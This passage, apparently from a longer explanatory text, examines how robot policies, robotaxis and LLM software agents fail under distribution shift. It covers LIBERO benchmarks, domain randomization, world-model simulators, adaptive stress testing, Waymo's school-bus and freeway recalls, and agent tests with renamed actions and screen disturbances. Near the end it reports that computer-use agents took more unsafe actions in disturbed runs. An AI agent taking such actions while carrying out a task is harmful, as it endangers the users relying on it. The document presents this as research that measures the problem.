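| *ΔWAM* | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% |

Moved objects remain difficult for robot arms. ΔWAM succeeded in only 58.4% of the tasks with a new layout. StellaVLA beat a comparable model by 23.5 points when the camera changed but by only 0.1 when the layout changed, because the positions in its demonstration no longer matched the scene.

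π0.5's results show how much depends on the choice of test. It scores about 86% on LIBERO-Plus and 11% on the LIBERO-PRO tasks that Xu and colleagues used. Most LIBERO-Plus changes leave the task itself alone, so a model that guesses the task from the scene can still succeed. In those LIBERO-PRO tasks, repeating the movements from training always fails.

### Widening the simulated conditions

One remedy is to train on a much wider range of conditions. In domain randomization, engineers randomly vary a simulator's settings during training, hoping that the real world will resemble some of the variations. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used it to train a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation. Standard software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the hand only had to turn them.

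The difference was largest for the network that located the cube in camera images. When it trained without randomization, it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in real images. With randomization, the errors were 7 degrees in simulation and 8 degrees in real images.

Choosing good ranges by hand had taken the team months on an earlier project, so they automated it:

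1. Training starts in a single simulated environment that matches measurements of the real hand. Each setting, such as friction or gravity, has a range that at first contains just one value.
2. The program picks a setting, fixes it at one end of its range and draws the other settings at random from theirs.
3. It records how well the policy performs and repeats this until it has enough results for that end of the range.
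4. If the average result is above an upper threshold, the program moves that end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, the program moves that end inward.
5. Throughout, the policy trains on conditions drawn from the current ranges.

The team tested the method on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, a dropped block or a timeout. To compare the ranges, they averaged the natural logarithm of the width over all d settings, where wᵢ is the width of the range for setting i:

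(1/d) × Σ ln wᵢ

| Training | Average log width | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, much longer training | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The 0.47 difference between the first two rows means the automatic ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide (e^0.47). The policy trained on them did slightly worse in simulation but about five times as well on the real hand. Each real-world figure averages only ten trials, with standard errors ranging from 1.1 to 6.4 successes, but the gap between the first row and the last is far too large to be due to chance.

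The policy from the team's earlier project, trained with hand-chosen ranges, had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but only 4.0 when they reran it after modifying the robot. Akkaya and colleagues had not retuned the ranges for the new hardware, and they blame this for the result in the first row.

The policy also had a memory, which let it use what had just happened to adjust its next movements. Akkaya and colleagues argue that with enough variety in its training environments, a network can't memorise a separate solution for each one, so it learns to adapt as it works. The finished system solved a real Rubik's cube after the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. In most experiments, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces, which are hard to judge from camera images.

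### Training on the altered tasks

Fei and colleagues tried the same remedy on a robot arm. They generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in altered LIBERO scenes and fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Most of the gain came from scenes with camera changes, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Training on the altered tasks also helped ZimaBlue's model handle a moved camera, raising its success there from 58.1% to 95.4% and its total score by 5.3 points.

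The same automatic process generated the training and test scenes, so a moved camera was no longer unfamiliar after this training. The gain resembles that of a CoinRun agent given more practice levels, and it doesn't show how the arm would handle a change the generator didn't include. Jiang and colleagues give an extreme example from SimplerEnv, where models are supposed to learn from real robots and then work in simulation. They trained a very small network for each task on 120 demonstrations recorded in the test simulator. Together these networks succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, one fewer than a much larger model with broad training.

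More varied training data can also make a model worse at the original task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) starts with a model that succeeds in 91.1% of standard tasks and 16.8% of tasks with a moved camera. Adding demonstrations from other camera positions raised success with a moved camera to 74.7% but lowered success on standard tasks to 78.7%. Training the model on the same moment seen from two cameras avoided this drop, with success rates of 93.6% on standard tasks and 79.8% with a moved camera. Also penalising the model for choosing different actions in the two views raised these rates to 94.2% and 87.2%.

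### Testing robots inside a video model

Testing a real robot requires hardware, space and people to reset the scene after each attempt. Ordinary simulators are cheaper, but Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robotic Video World Models* that engineers have to build every simulated object and that these simulators handle soft materials such as cloth poorly. A video world model is a learned simulator that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after its actions. The robot's policy chooses a movement based on an image, the world model generates the next images, and the policy responds to those.

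In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to predict how well robot policies would perform. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

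The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least, the cloth more and the new objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it was calculated from only a handful of conditions.

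The real trials also show a limit of varied training data. The policies had learned from a year of varied demonstrations on a fleet of robots, yet every version the team tested with new objects had a low success rate. The simulated videos show a possible reason, as the robot reached for a banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, much as the arms in LIBERO fetched the soup instead of the sauce.

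In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared results from a world model with RoboArena, a public ranking based on real trials. They ran eight policies in the world model, starting from the opening images of those trials, and had a language model score 4,186 videos. These scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.970, close to the 0.976 that otherwise identical rankings would give if two neighbouring policies were swapped. The whole evaluation took about 100 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

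A high correlation means that predicted and real scores rise together, but the scores can still differ. A simulator that halved every policy's success rate would have a correlation of 1. A developer could use it to find the better of two policies, but not to judge whether that policy is good enough to deploy.

### A simulator with gaps of its own

Distribution shift also affects world models, because they learn from a limited set of videos. Their errors compound as well, because they learn from real images but then have to continue from images they generated. Jeon and colleagues therefore trained their model partly on its own slightly faulty images, an approach similar to DAgger.

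The generated videos still contain some errors. Mei and colleagues describe videos in which objects appear, vanish or change shape in impossible ways. In one of the Veo videos, a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. Choromanski and colleagues find that contact with small objects is especially hard to simulate, which matters because much of these robots' work is picking up small objects.

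A good policy can look bad if an object vanishes from the simulated video. Jeon and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring each video from 0 to 5 instead of as a success or failure, with partial credit if the simulator broke down after the robot had reached the object. When videos were scored only as success or failure, the correlation between the rankings fell to 0.922. Partial credit can also be too generous, because a policy that was about to drop a cup can get 4 points if the cup disappears first.

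A simulator is harder to check in places where nobody has tested a real robot. Jeon and colleagues edited the opening images to show eight extreme settings, including a mine tunnel and the inside of a spacecraft, and report a correlation of 0.970 between the simulated results and the ordinary RoboArena scores. They did not compare the results with real trials in such settings. A simulator that changed the scenery but left out weightlessness could agree with the ordinary scores just as well.

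The policy and the simulator may also have the same gaps. If neither has learned from examples of wet glass, the policy may grip too loosely and the simulator's video may still show the glass rising with the hand. KataGo's self-play had a similar problem.

Choromanski and colleagues recommend combining many simulated tests with a few careful ones on real robots. In their own tests, the simulator predicted that a robot would close a laptop with scissors still lying on it. When they set up the scene with real props, the robot did the same.

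## Robotaxis at school buses and closed freeway lanes

Waymo, whose researchers built ChauffeurNet, now runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). By the company's own analysis, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Since autumn 2025, Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and both kinds of incidents continued after the company updated the software. These situations are a tiny part of all driving, so even a very large number of miles is weak evidence of how well the cars handle them.

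### Miles without an incident

Suppose a type of crash happens r times per mile on average, and each crash is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). If r is 3/n, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. A higher rate would make it even less likely, so statisticians use 3/n as the upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence. After 10 million miles without such a crash, the true rate could still be one per 3.3 million miles.

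In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, start from an American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher.

To judge how well the cars handle a rare situation, we need to know how often they have faced it. If a car came across a stopped school bus once in 50,000 miles, 10 million miles would include 200 such buses. Even if the cars had stopped correctly for all 200, their failure rate could still be as high as 3/200, or one bus in 67.

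The limit also applies only to the software that drove those miles. Waymo's cars had covered more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week, according to a federal document quoted in School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. A software release in August then made the cars start driving past stopped school buses, which earlier versions hadn't done, so the earlier miles couldn't have revealed the problem.

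### Searching for the likeliest crash

Developers also look for failures in simulation, but most random simulated trips, like most real ones, are uneventful. Adaptive stress testing instead trains the surroundings to make the system fail, much as Wang and colleagues trained an opponent against KataGo, except that it looks for the most probable failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to test software that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk.

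At each step t, the search chooses a disturbance x_t, such as a pedestrian speeding up or an error in the car's sensor readings. A model of ordinary traffic gives the probability p(x_t) of that disturbance. In simplified form, the total reward for a run is

Σ ln p(x_t) if the run ends in a collision

Σ ln p(x_t) − (α + β × d) if it doesn't

where d is the distance by which the car missed the pedestrian, and α and β are large constants. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the most probable collision earns the highest reward. The penalty makes a collision worth more than a miss, and because it shrinks with d, the search can also learn from near misses.

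For example, suppose a pedestrian takes three steps and the car hits them if they get at least two metres further than it expected. At each step, the pedestrian walks normally with a probability of 0.9, walks fast and gains one metre with a probability of 0.09, or runs and gains two metres with a probability of 0.01. With a penalty of 100 for a run without a collision, some of the possible sequences earn these rewards:

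| Pedestrian's steps | Collision | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal, normal, normal | no | 0.729 | −100.32 |
| fast, fast, normal | yes | 0.0073 | −4.92 |
| run, normal, normal | yes | 0.0081 | −4.82 |
| run, run, normal | yes | 0.00009 | −9.32 |

The search would choose the single burst of running, in any of the three positions. An engineer then knows which collision to look at first, but not how often collisions happen. The sequences that end in a collision have a combined probability of 5.2%, more than six times the probability of the most likely one.

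In a comparison by Koren and colleagues, deep reinforcement learning found likelier collisions than a tree search, with fewer calls to the simulator. But a likely collision doesn't always reveal a fault in the car's driving. For example, a pedestrian may run into the side of the car. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find collisions the car could not have avoided, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. They changed the reward to favour cases where the car had behaved improperly and cases that differed from earlier finds.

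### Traffic that is dangerous on purpose

Estimating a crash rate requires a different method. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated drivers around a car to make dangerous moves much more often than real drivers do. They then corrected the results with importance weights, which domain adaptation also uses.

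Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one of 10,000 real encounters, and the test raises this to one in ten. Each resulting crash then gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1, or 0.001. If 10,000 test encounters produce 50 crashes, their total weight is 0.05, so the estimated rate in real traffic is five crashes per million encounters. It would take about 10 million encounters in ordinary traffic to produce 50 crashes, a thousand times as many as in the test.

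Such drivers are hard to train because nearly every moment of a normal drive has no bearing on whether a crash follows. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which is why they call the method dense. They tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track while software added simulated traffic around it. The method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

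The estimate is unbiased only if the traffic model gives the right probability for each move. If the model makes sharp cut-ins twice as common as they are on real roads, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins doubles too. If the model contains no officers directing traffic by hand, the test can't measure how the car responds to them.

### StressDream: choosing the noise behind a video

Video world models can show many scenes that nobody has programmed, but most of their videos show ordinary outcomes. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drops an open bag from high above a table. The contents may spill, but an engineer who generates only a few videos may never see that happen.

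The world models they use are diffusion models, which turn random noise into video. For a given scene and a given series of actions, the noise alone determines which video comes out. StressDream searches for noise that leads to trouble:

1. An engineer describes an event in words, such as a collision.
2. The world model generates a video from random noise and the car's planned actions.
3. A model that connects images with text judges whether the video shows the event. The score is ln P(yes) − ln P(no).
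4. The program adjusts the noise in the direction that raises the score, with penalties for noise that no longer looks random. It then generates a new video and repeats.

The search needs the penalties because it can itself cause a distribution shift. The driving model's noise consists of about a million numbers, and changing them freely can produce noise unlike any used in training. The resulting video may show an impossible crash, such as one with a car that appears out of nowhere.

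Preferring noise with a high probability density doesn't solve this, because the densest point of the noise distribution is all zeros, which random sampling practically never produces. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but real sequences nearly always have about 600 heads. A vector of a million random numbers of the kind these models use almost always has a length within 3 of 1,000, the square root of a million. One penalty therefore keeps the length near this value. Two others discourage regular patterns across the image and correlations between the numbers.

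Seo and colleagues first tried the method on a simple simulated car whose steering reversed at random 20% of the time. They could calculate exactly which actions might lead to failure, and they report that the method produced failures only where they were possible. With larger models of driving and robot manipulation, the method raised the share of possible failures that the evaluation detected from 54% to 94%. Choosing safer actions based on its predictions raised a robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%.

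In this method, the world model determines which events count as plausible. A model trained on few videos of school buses may rate a common situation as impossible or an impossible one as common. The search also doesn't estimate how probable an event is. A video of a collision might represent one future in ten or one in a billion, and a developer would respond very differently to the two.

### Giving way to a stopped school bus

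American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, since children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars sometimes didn't stop, and the company explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

Waymo had designed the software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software could wrongly classify the car as being in the way and make it drive on to clear the road while the bus was still signalling. The blocking-avoidance feature was not new, but it caused trouble only after the August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.

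The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known case was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then went on before the stop arm had retracted. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on October 17. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and an update reached all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The formal recall followed on December 10.

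Waymo attributed 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. If the fleet was still driving about 2 million miles a week, it covered about 18 million miles between mid-September and the end of the update, or 1.5 million for each citation. At that rate, a trial of 2 million miles would have had about a one in four chance of producing no citations. Violations were probably more frequent than citations, since the first known case led to no citation, so a trial that recorded every violation would have been more likely to reveal the fault.

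### Incidents after the update

The Austin school district in Texas had counted 19 violations by early December. According to School Bus Fleet, five came after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 to say updates were in place. Some of these may have involved cars that didn't have the update yet. But CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports another violation on December 1, two weeks after the last car had received the update.

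A later case had a different cause from the one in the recall report. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. The car asked a remote helper in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the helper replied "No". The car then drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car. The helper's answer was wrong, whereas the guarantee for the kitchen robot that asks for help assumes that the person always answers correctly.

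In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, a recall query numbered RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA opened the query to establish whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

A majority of incidents after the update also can't show on its own whether the update helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the rest of the school year lasted roughly 27. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, three-quarters would have fallen in the later period. A smaller majority would be consistent with a partial improvement, and a growing fleet would have more incidents each week even if the rate per mile stayed the same. The counts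 that could settle this are confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post summarising the federal filing.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but those months include the summer holiday, when few school buses run, and a car can break the rule without being cited. To put an upper limit on the failure rate, we would need to know how many signalling buses the cars had met and whether a camera or an officer would have caught each failure.

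### Closed lanes, reopened freeways

Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025. The following April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

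NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's explanation that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The update was meant to correct both faults and make a car slow down whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote helpers more ways to assist a car that had entered one.

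NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a June 17 letter acknowledging the recall, describes the remedy as still under development, although Waymo had started installing it the day before. Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on June 25, and all 3,871 had the update by June 29.

The next recall report listed eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series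 Of Incidents*).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Paoletto adds that the department had found the earlier corrective measures insufficient. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

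The company filed two more recalls on November 19. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the one for closed lanes still had no software remedy. The other concerns intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

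Waymo had also recalled its cars in May because they might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). These are all the recalls from December 2025 to November 2026 described here:

| Recall | Cars | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | driving on while a school bus is signalling | software update, completed November 17, 2025 |
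| May 2026 | 3,791 | not stopping for a flooded lane | interim measures at the time of filing |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | entering freeway construction zones | software update, completed June 29 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | entering closed freeway lanes | no driverless freeway rides until there is a remedy |
| November 2026 | apparently also 4,488 | misreading manual traffic control | software update, completed November 6 |

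Each recall update goes to the whole fleet, so the number of cars recalled mainly reflects the fleet's size rather than how many cars did something wrong.

The freeway incidents also show why the independence assumption behind 3/n is doubtful for a fleet. The 13 entries in the spring fell on only three days. When many cars run the same software and meet similar closures on the same night, one fault can produce several entries within hours and then none for weeks. A month without entries may only mean that the fleet met no difficult closures. As with the patches to KataGo, an update can fix the failures that prompted it and still fail on new variations.

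### When every car asks at once

Waymo's remote helpers advise cars when the driving software's output is uncertain. This works well as long as cars need help at different times, but a single event can leave much of a fleet needing help at once.

On December 20, 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections. The company explained on its blog a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but their requests came so close together that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

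Suppose 800 cars each request help once an hour, and 20 helpers each take half a minute to answer. The fleet sends about 13 requests a minute, and the helpers can answer 40. If the requests are independent, their number per minute typically varies by about 4, so the helpers can easily keep up.

If each car asks again after every five minutes of driving in a power cut, the helpers can still give only 40 answers a minute, or one per car every 20 minutes. Each car therefore drives for five minutes and waits for 15, so about 600 of the 800 cars are waiting at any moment. The waiting cars may also block other traffic, including emergency vehicles, which are more necessary during a power cut.

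Removing the wait in this example would take nearly four times as many helpers, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer requests. That reduces the load, but it also removes a check on the car's judgement in the unusual conditions the check was meant for. Fewer requests are an improvement only if the cars are usually right about unlit traffic lights, which the 7,000 crossings suggest but don't prove.

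The overload is a separate problem from whether each car requests help at the right times. The kitchen robot's guarantee, for instance, does not limit how many robots request help in the same minute. A fleet operator has to plan for events that affect many cars at once, and records from normal days contain few such events.

### Fewer injuries and repeated violations

Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Potter also cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

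The 82% figure covers injury crashes, so it doesn't count the behavior behind the recalls unless someone is hurt. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone is left out. The reports describe no injuries from the school bus violations or the incidents at freeway closures, so these don't change the figure, however many there were. A crash near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 would count. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the company reported minor injuries.

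If 50 of the violations had injured schoolchildren or road workers, that would have been a serious failure, but the average injury crash rate might have changed little. If comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave about 194. Adding 50 injury crashes would bring the total to 244, and Waymo could still report a 77% reduction.

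An injury rate is also much easier to measure than a failure rate at school buses. With about 194 crashes, chance would shift the 82% by only two or three percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the human drivers in the comparison faced the same roads and conditions, and the analysis depends on the company's own choices there. The analysis also ends in June, before the autumn's freeway incidents.

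Human drivers break these rules too, as the five other vehicles in Austin did. Before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often people improperly pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't give the rates. Without those rates and the number of school buses Waymo's cars have encountered, nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars handle this situation better or worse than people do.

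A low average isn't enough to show that the cars should be on freeways, either. A car that drives at speed through a group of workers could kill several people, even if the first few dozen entries into closed lanes harmed no one. California's regulator judged this possible harm too great to wait for more data. Waymo's cars could still carry passengers on city streets, where most of the evidence for their safety was presumably gathered.

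### Missing data or faulty design

Public evidence does not show which of these incidents came from gaps in training data and which from other design faults. The recall reports describe what the software did wrong, but not how Waymo built or trained the part that failed.

The school bus fault began with a new method of predicting other road users' behaviour. The method may have learned from too few examples of stopped buses, or its predictions may have been good but Waymo's rule about giving way badly designed. The update changed which of the two goals took priority. That would have been a quick remedy for either cause, so it doesn't show which one was responsible.

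Failing to recognise a freeway construction zone could well result from limited data, since closures vary in their cones, signs, lighting and layout. Giving too much weight to another hazard would be a fault in how the car chooses between dangers, although that choice may also be learned. Waymo joined the two explanations with "and/or" and didn't report how many entries into closed lanes each accounted for.

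The case of the hidden officer might be a memory problem, as with Bagnell's forest aircraft. But Waymo has published too little about the collision to show whether its car failed to retain the officer's instruction or misinterpreted it.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Waymo and the Austin school district reportedly collected data on the district's buses, which could help the cars recognise active signals without asking for help. In the January case, the car might then not have relied on the helper's wrong answer. More pictures of buses would do little to stop a car that recognises the signals but drives on to get out of the way.

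Outside researchers could begin to separate these causes if Waymo published each incident with the software version and the car's detections and predictions. They could also replay the scenes with the detections corrected by hand. If the car then stopped, the fault would lie in its perception; otherwise, it would lie in how the car used the information.

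## Software agents when the interface changes

Outsiders can't replay a robotaxi's mistakes, but researchers can run a software agent through the same task many times and change one detail of a website each time. These agents are language models that carry out tasks on a computer or phone, such as buying a product or changing a setting. They work in a loop:

1. The model receives the task, a description of the actions it may take, and the current state of the page or program.
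2. It writes its next action as text.
3. Other software carries out the action if it has a valid form, and otherwise returns an error message.
4. The model receives the result and chooses its next action, until it finishes or runs out of steps.

Some agents receive a page as text with numbered links and answer with a command such as "click 7". Others receive a screenshot and answer with the coordinates of the point to click. Others call named tools, such as a function that searches a database.

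Developers often improve these agents by imitation, fine-tuning a weaker model on recordings of a stronger model performing the tasks. If the test uses the same websites and commands as the recordings, a model that scores higher after fine-tuning may have learned what each action does, or only that the word "click" usually comes next on this kind of page. This is another case of underspecification, because both can lead to the same score.

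### Renamed actions

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations with a test called PIPE, which renames an agent's actions but keeps the tasks, the action descriptions and the actions' effects. One version uses synonyms, so that "click" becomes "press". The other uses meaningless names, so the agent has to work out what each action does from its description. The right action still follows from the text the agent receives, so the renaming is a covariate shift.

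The AgentLM models in the table were trained on recorded runs from AgentBench, a collection of test environments. The GPT models are not known to have had such training. The scores are for AgentBench's simulated online shop, and the second renaming is apparently the one with meaningless names.

| Model | Original names | First renaming | Second renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
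| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

AgentLM-14b had the best score with the original names, but after the first renaming it scored less than a seventh as much as the weakest GPT model. Unlike the other models without this training, GPT-5-mini had its score collapse under the second renaming. In another collection's version of the shop, its score fell from 21.9 to 6.7 under one renaming and 7.3 under the other. The other two GPT models mostly maintained their scores, so the new names don't make shopping harder for every model.

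The drop in performance also varied between tasks. On database questions, AgentLM-14b scored about 38 regardless of the names used, while the much larger AgentLM-70b fell from 42 to 2 with one set of changed names and to 13.3 with another.

In one failed run, an agent kept sending "click" commands although the error messages listed "find" and "press" as the only valid actions. Models without the training almost never used the old names. A teacher that knows the right names rarely gets such an error message, so its recordings probably contain few examples of how to respond to one. Training on corrections of the agent's own runs, as DAgger does, would supply those examples.

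### Gains that partly carry over

Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models on recordings from AgentGym, a second collection, and tested them before and after. These are the scores of one of them, Qwen3-14B:

| Task | Fine-tuning | Original names | First renaming | Second renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | before | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Online shop | after | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
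| Science experiments | before | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
| Science experiments | after | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 |
| Household chores | before | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Household chores | after | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |

In the shop, the fine-tuned model kept nearly all of its gain after the renaming, so training on recorded runs doesn't necessarily cause a collapse like AgentLM's. The AgentLM models come from the older Llama 2 family and learned from different recordings, and either difference could explain the contrast. In the science tasks, the fine-tuned model kept about half of its gain after the first renaming and a sixth after the second. In the household tasks, it did worse than the original model under both renamings.

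Fine-tuning can also damage a skill without any renaming. Qwen3-14B's score in a maze game fell from 100 to 32 with the original names.

To measure the habit directly, Gu and colleagues offered each action under its old name and a synonym at the same time, then counted how often the agent used each. Their measure, interface reliance, is

exp( average over tasks of ln[(old + 1) / (new + 1)] )

where "old" and "new" are the numbers of times the agent used each name in a task. Suppose an agent uses the old name seven times and the new one once in one task, and each name three times in another. The two ratios are 4 and 1, and the measure is their geometric mean, 2. An agent with no preference scores about 1.

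In AgentBench's household tasks, the middle-sized AgentLM scored 15.5 and the largest scored 9.9, which indicates a strong preference for the old names. In the shopping tasks, they scored 1.00 and 0.93, which indicates little or no preference, even though renaming had ruined their results there. An agent can evidently use two names equally when both are available and still fail when the familiar one is missing, so a low score on this measure doesn't show that an agent can cope with a new interface.

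The usual test score can also mislead a developer deciding when to stop training. Early in Qwen3-8B's training on database tasks, its score with the original names rose while its scores with new names fell. Longer training recovered much of the loss on these tasks, but not in the science experiments. Gu and colleagues suggest splitting long recordings into simpler ones that each focus on one tool.

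### Pop-ups, delays and incoming calls

In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left the commands unchanged and disturbed the screens instead. They ran seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks with 42 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, misleading titles and incoming calls. Six agents used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent tried each task three times and passed if it succeeded at least once.

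All seven agents completed fewer tasks with the disturbances. The five desktop and web agents completed between 13.8% and 42.9% fewer. The completion rate of the best of these five fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and that of the worst fell from 31.3% to 17.9%.

The two phone agents both used GPT-5.5, and both completed 40% of the undisturbed tasks. With disturbances, one completed nine of the 35 tasks (25.7%) and the other completed three (8.6%). The software around the model may therefore matter a great deal, because it determines what input the model receives and how it can respond. But with so few tasks, chance could account for part of the gap.

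Timing disturbances, such as delays and interruptions, caused the largest average loss, at 35.3%, compared with 16.0% for visual changes. Some visual changes, such as a greyscale blur, had almost no effect, while an incoming call could stop every task it interrupted.

Agents also took more unsafe actions in disturbed runs, even though nobody was attacking them. A user who checks only whether the task got done would miss these actions. The agent built on Claude avoided the unsafe actions listed for each task in 98.6% of undisturbed runs and 78.6% of disturbed ones. For the weaker phone agent, the rate fell from 100% to 54.3%.

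Counting the best of three attempts can make an agent look more robust than it is. Suppose a disturbance lowers the chance of success in a single attempt from 50% to 30%, a relative loss of 40%. The chance of at least one success in three independent attempts falls from 87.5% to 65.7%, a relative loss of 25%. A limit of ten steps per attempt could make an agent look less robust, because it may need extra steps to recover. People completed all the sample tasks they tried within ten steps.

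### When one click is no longer enough

A harder change leaves the screen looking the same but alters what an action does. In *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), some buttons that normally respond to a single click need a double click, and a single click only selects them. This is a concept shift, because the right action for the same screen has changed. In another version, text on the page states the new rule.

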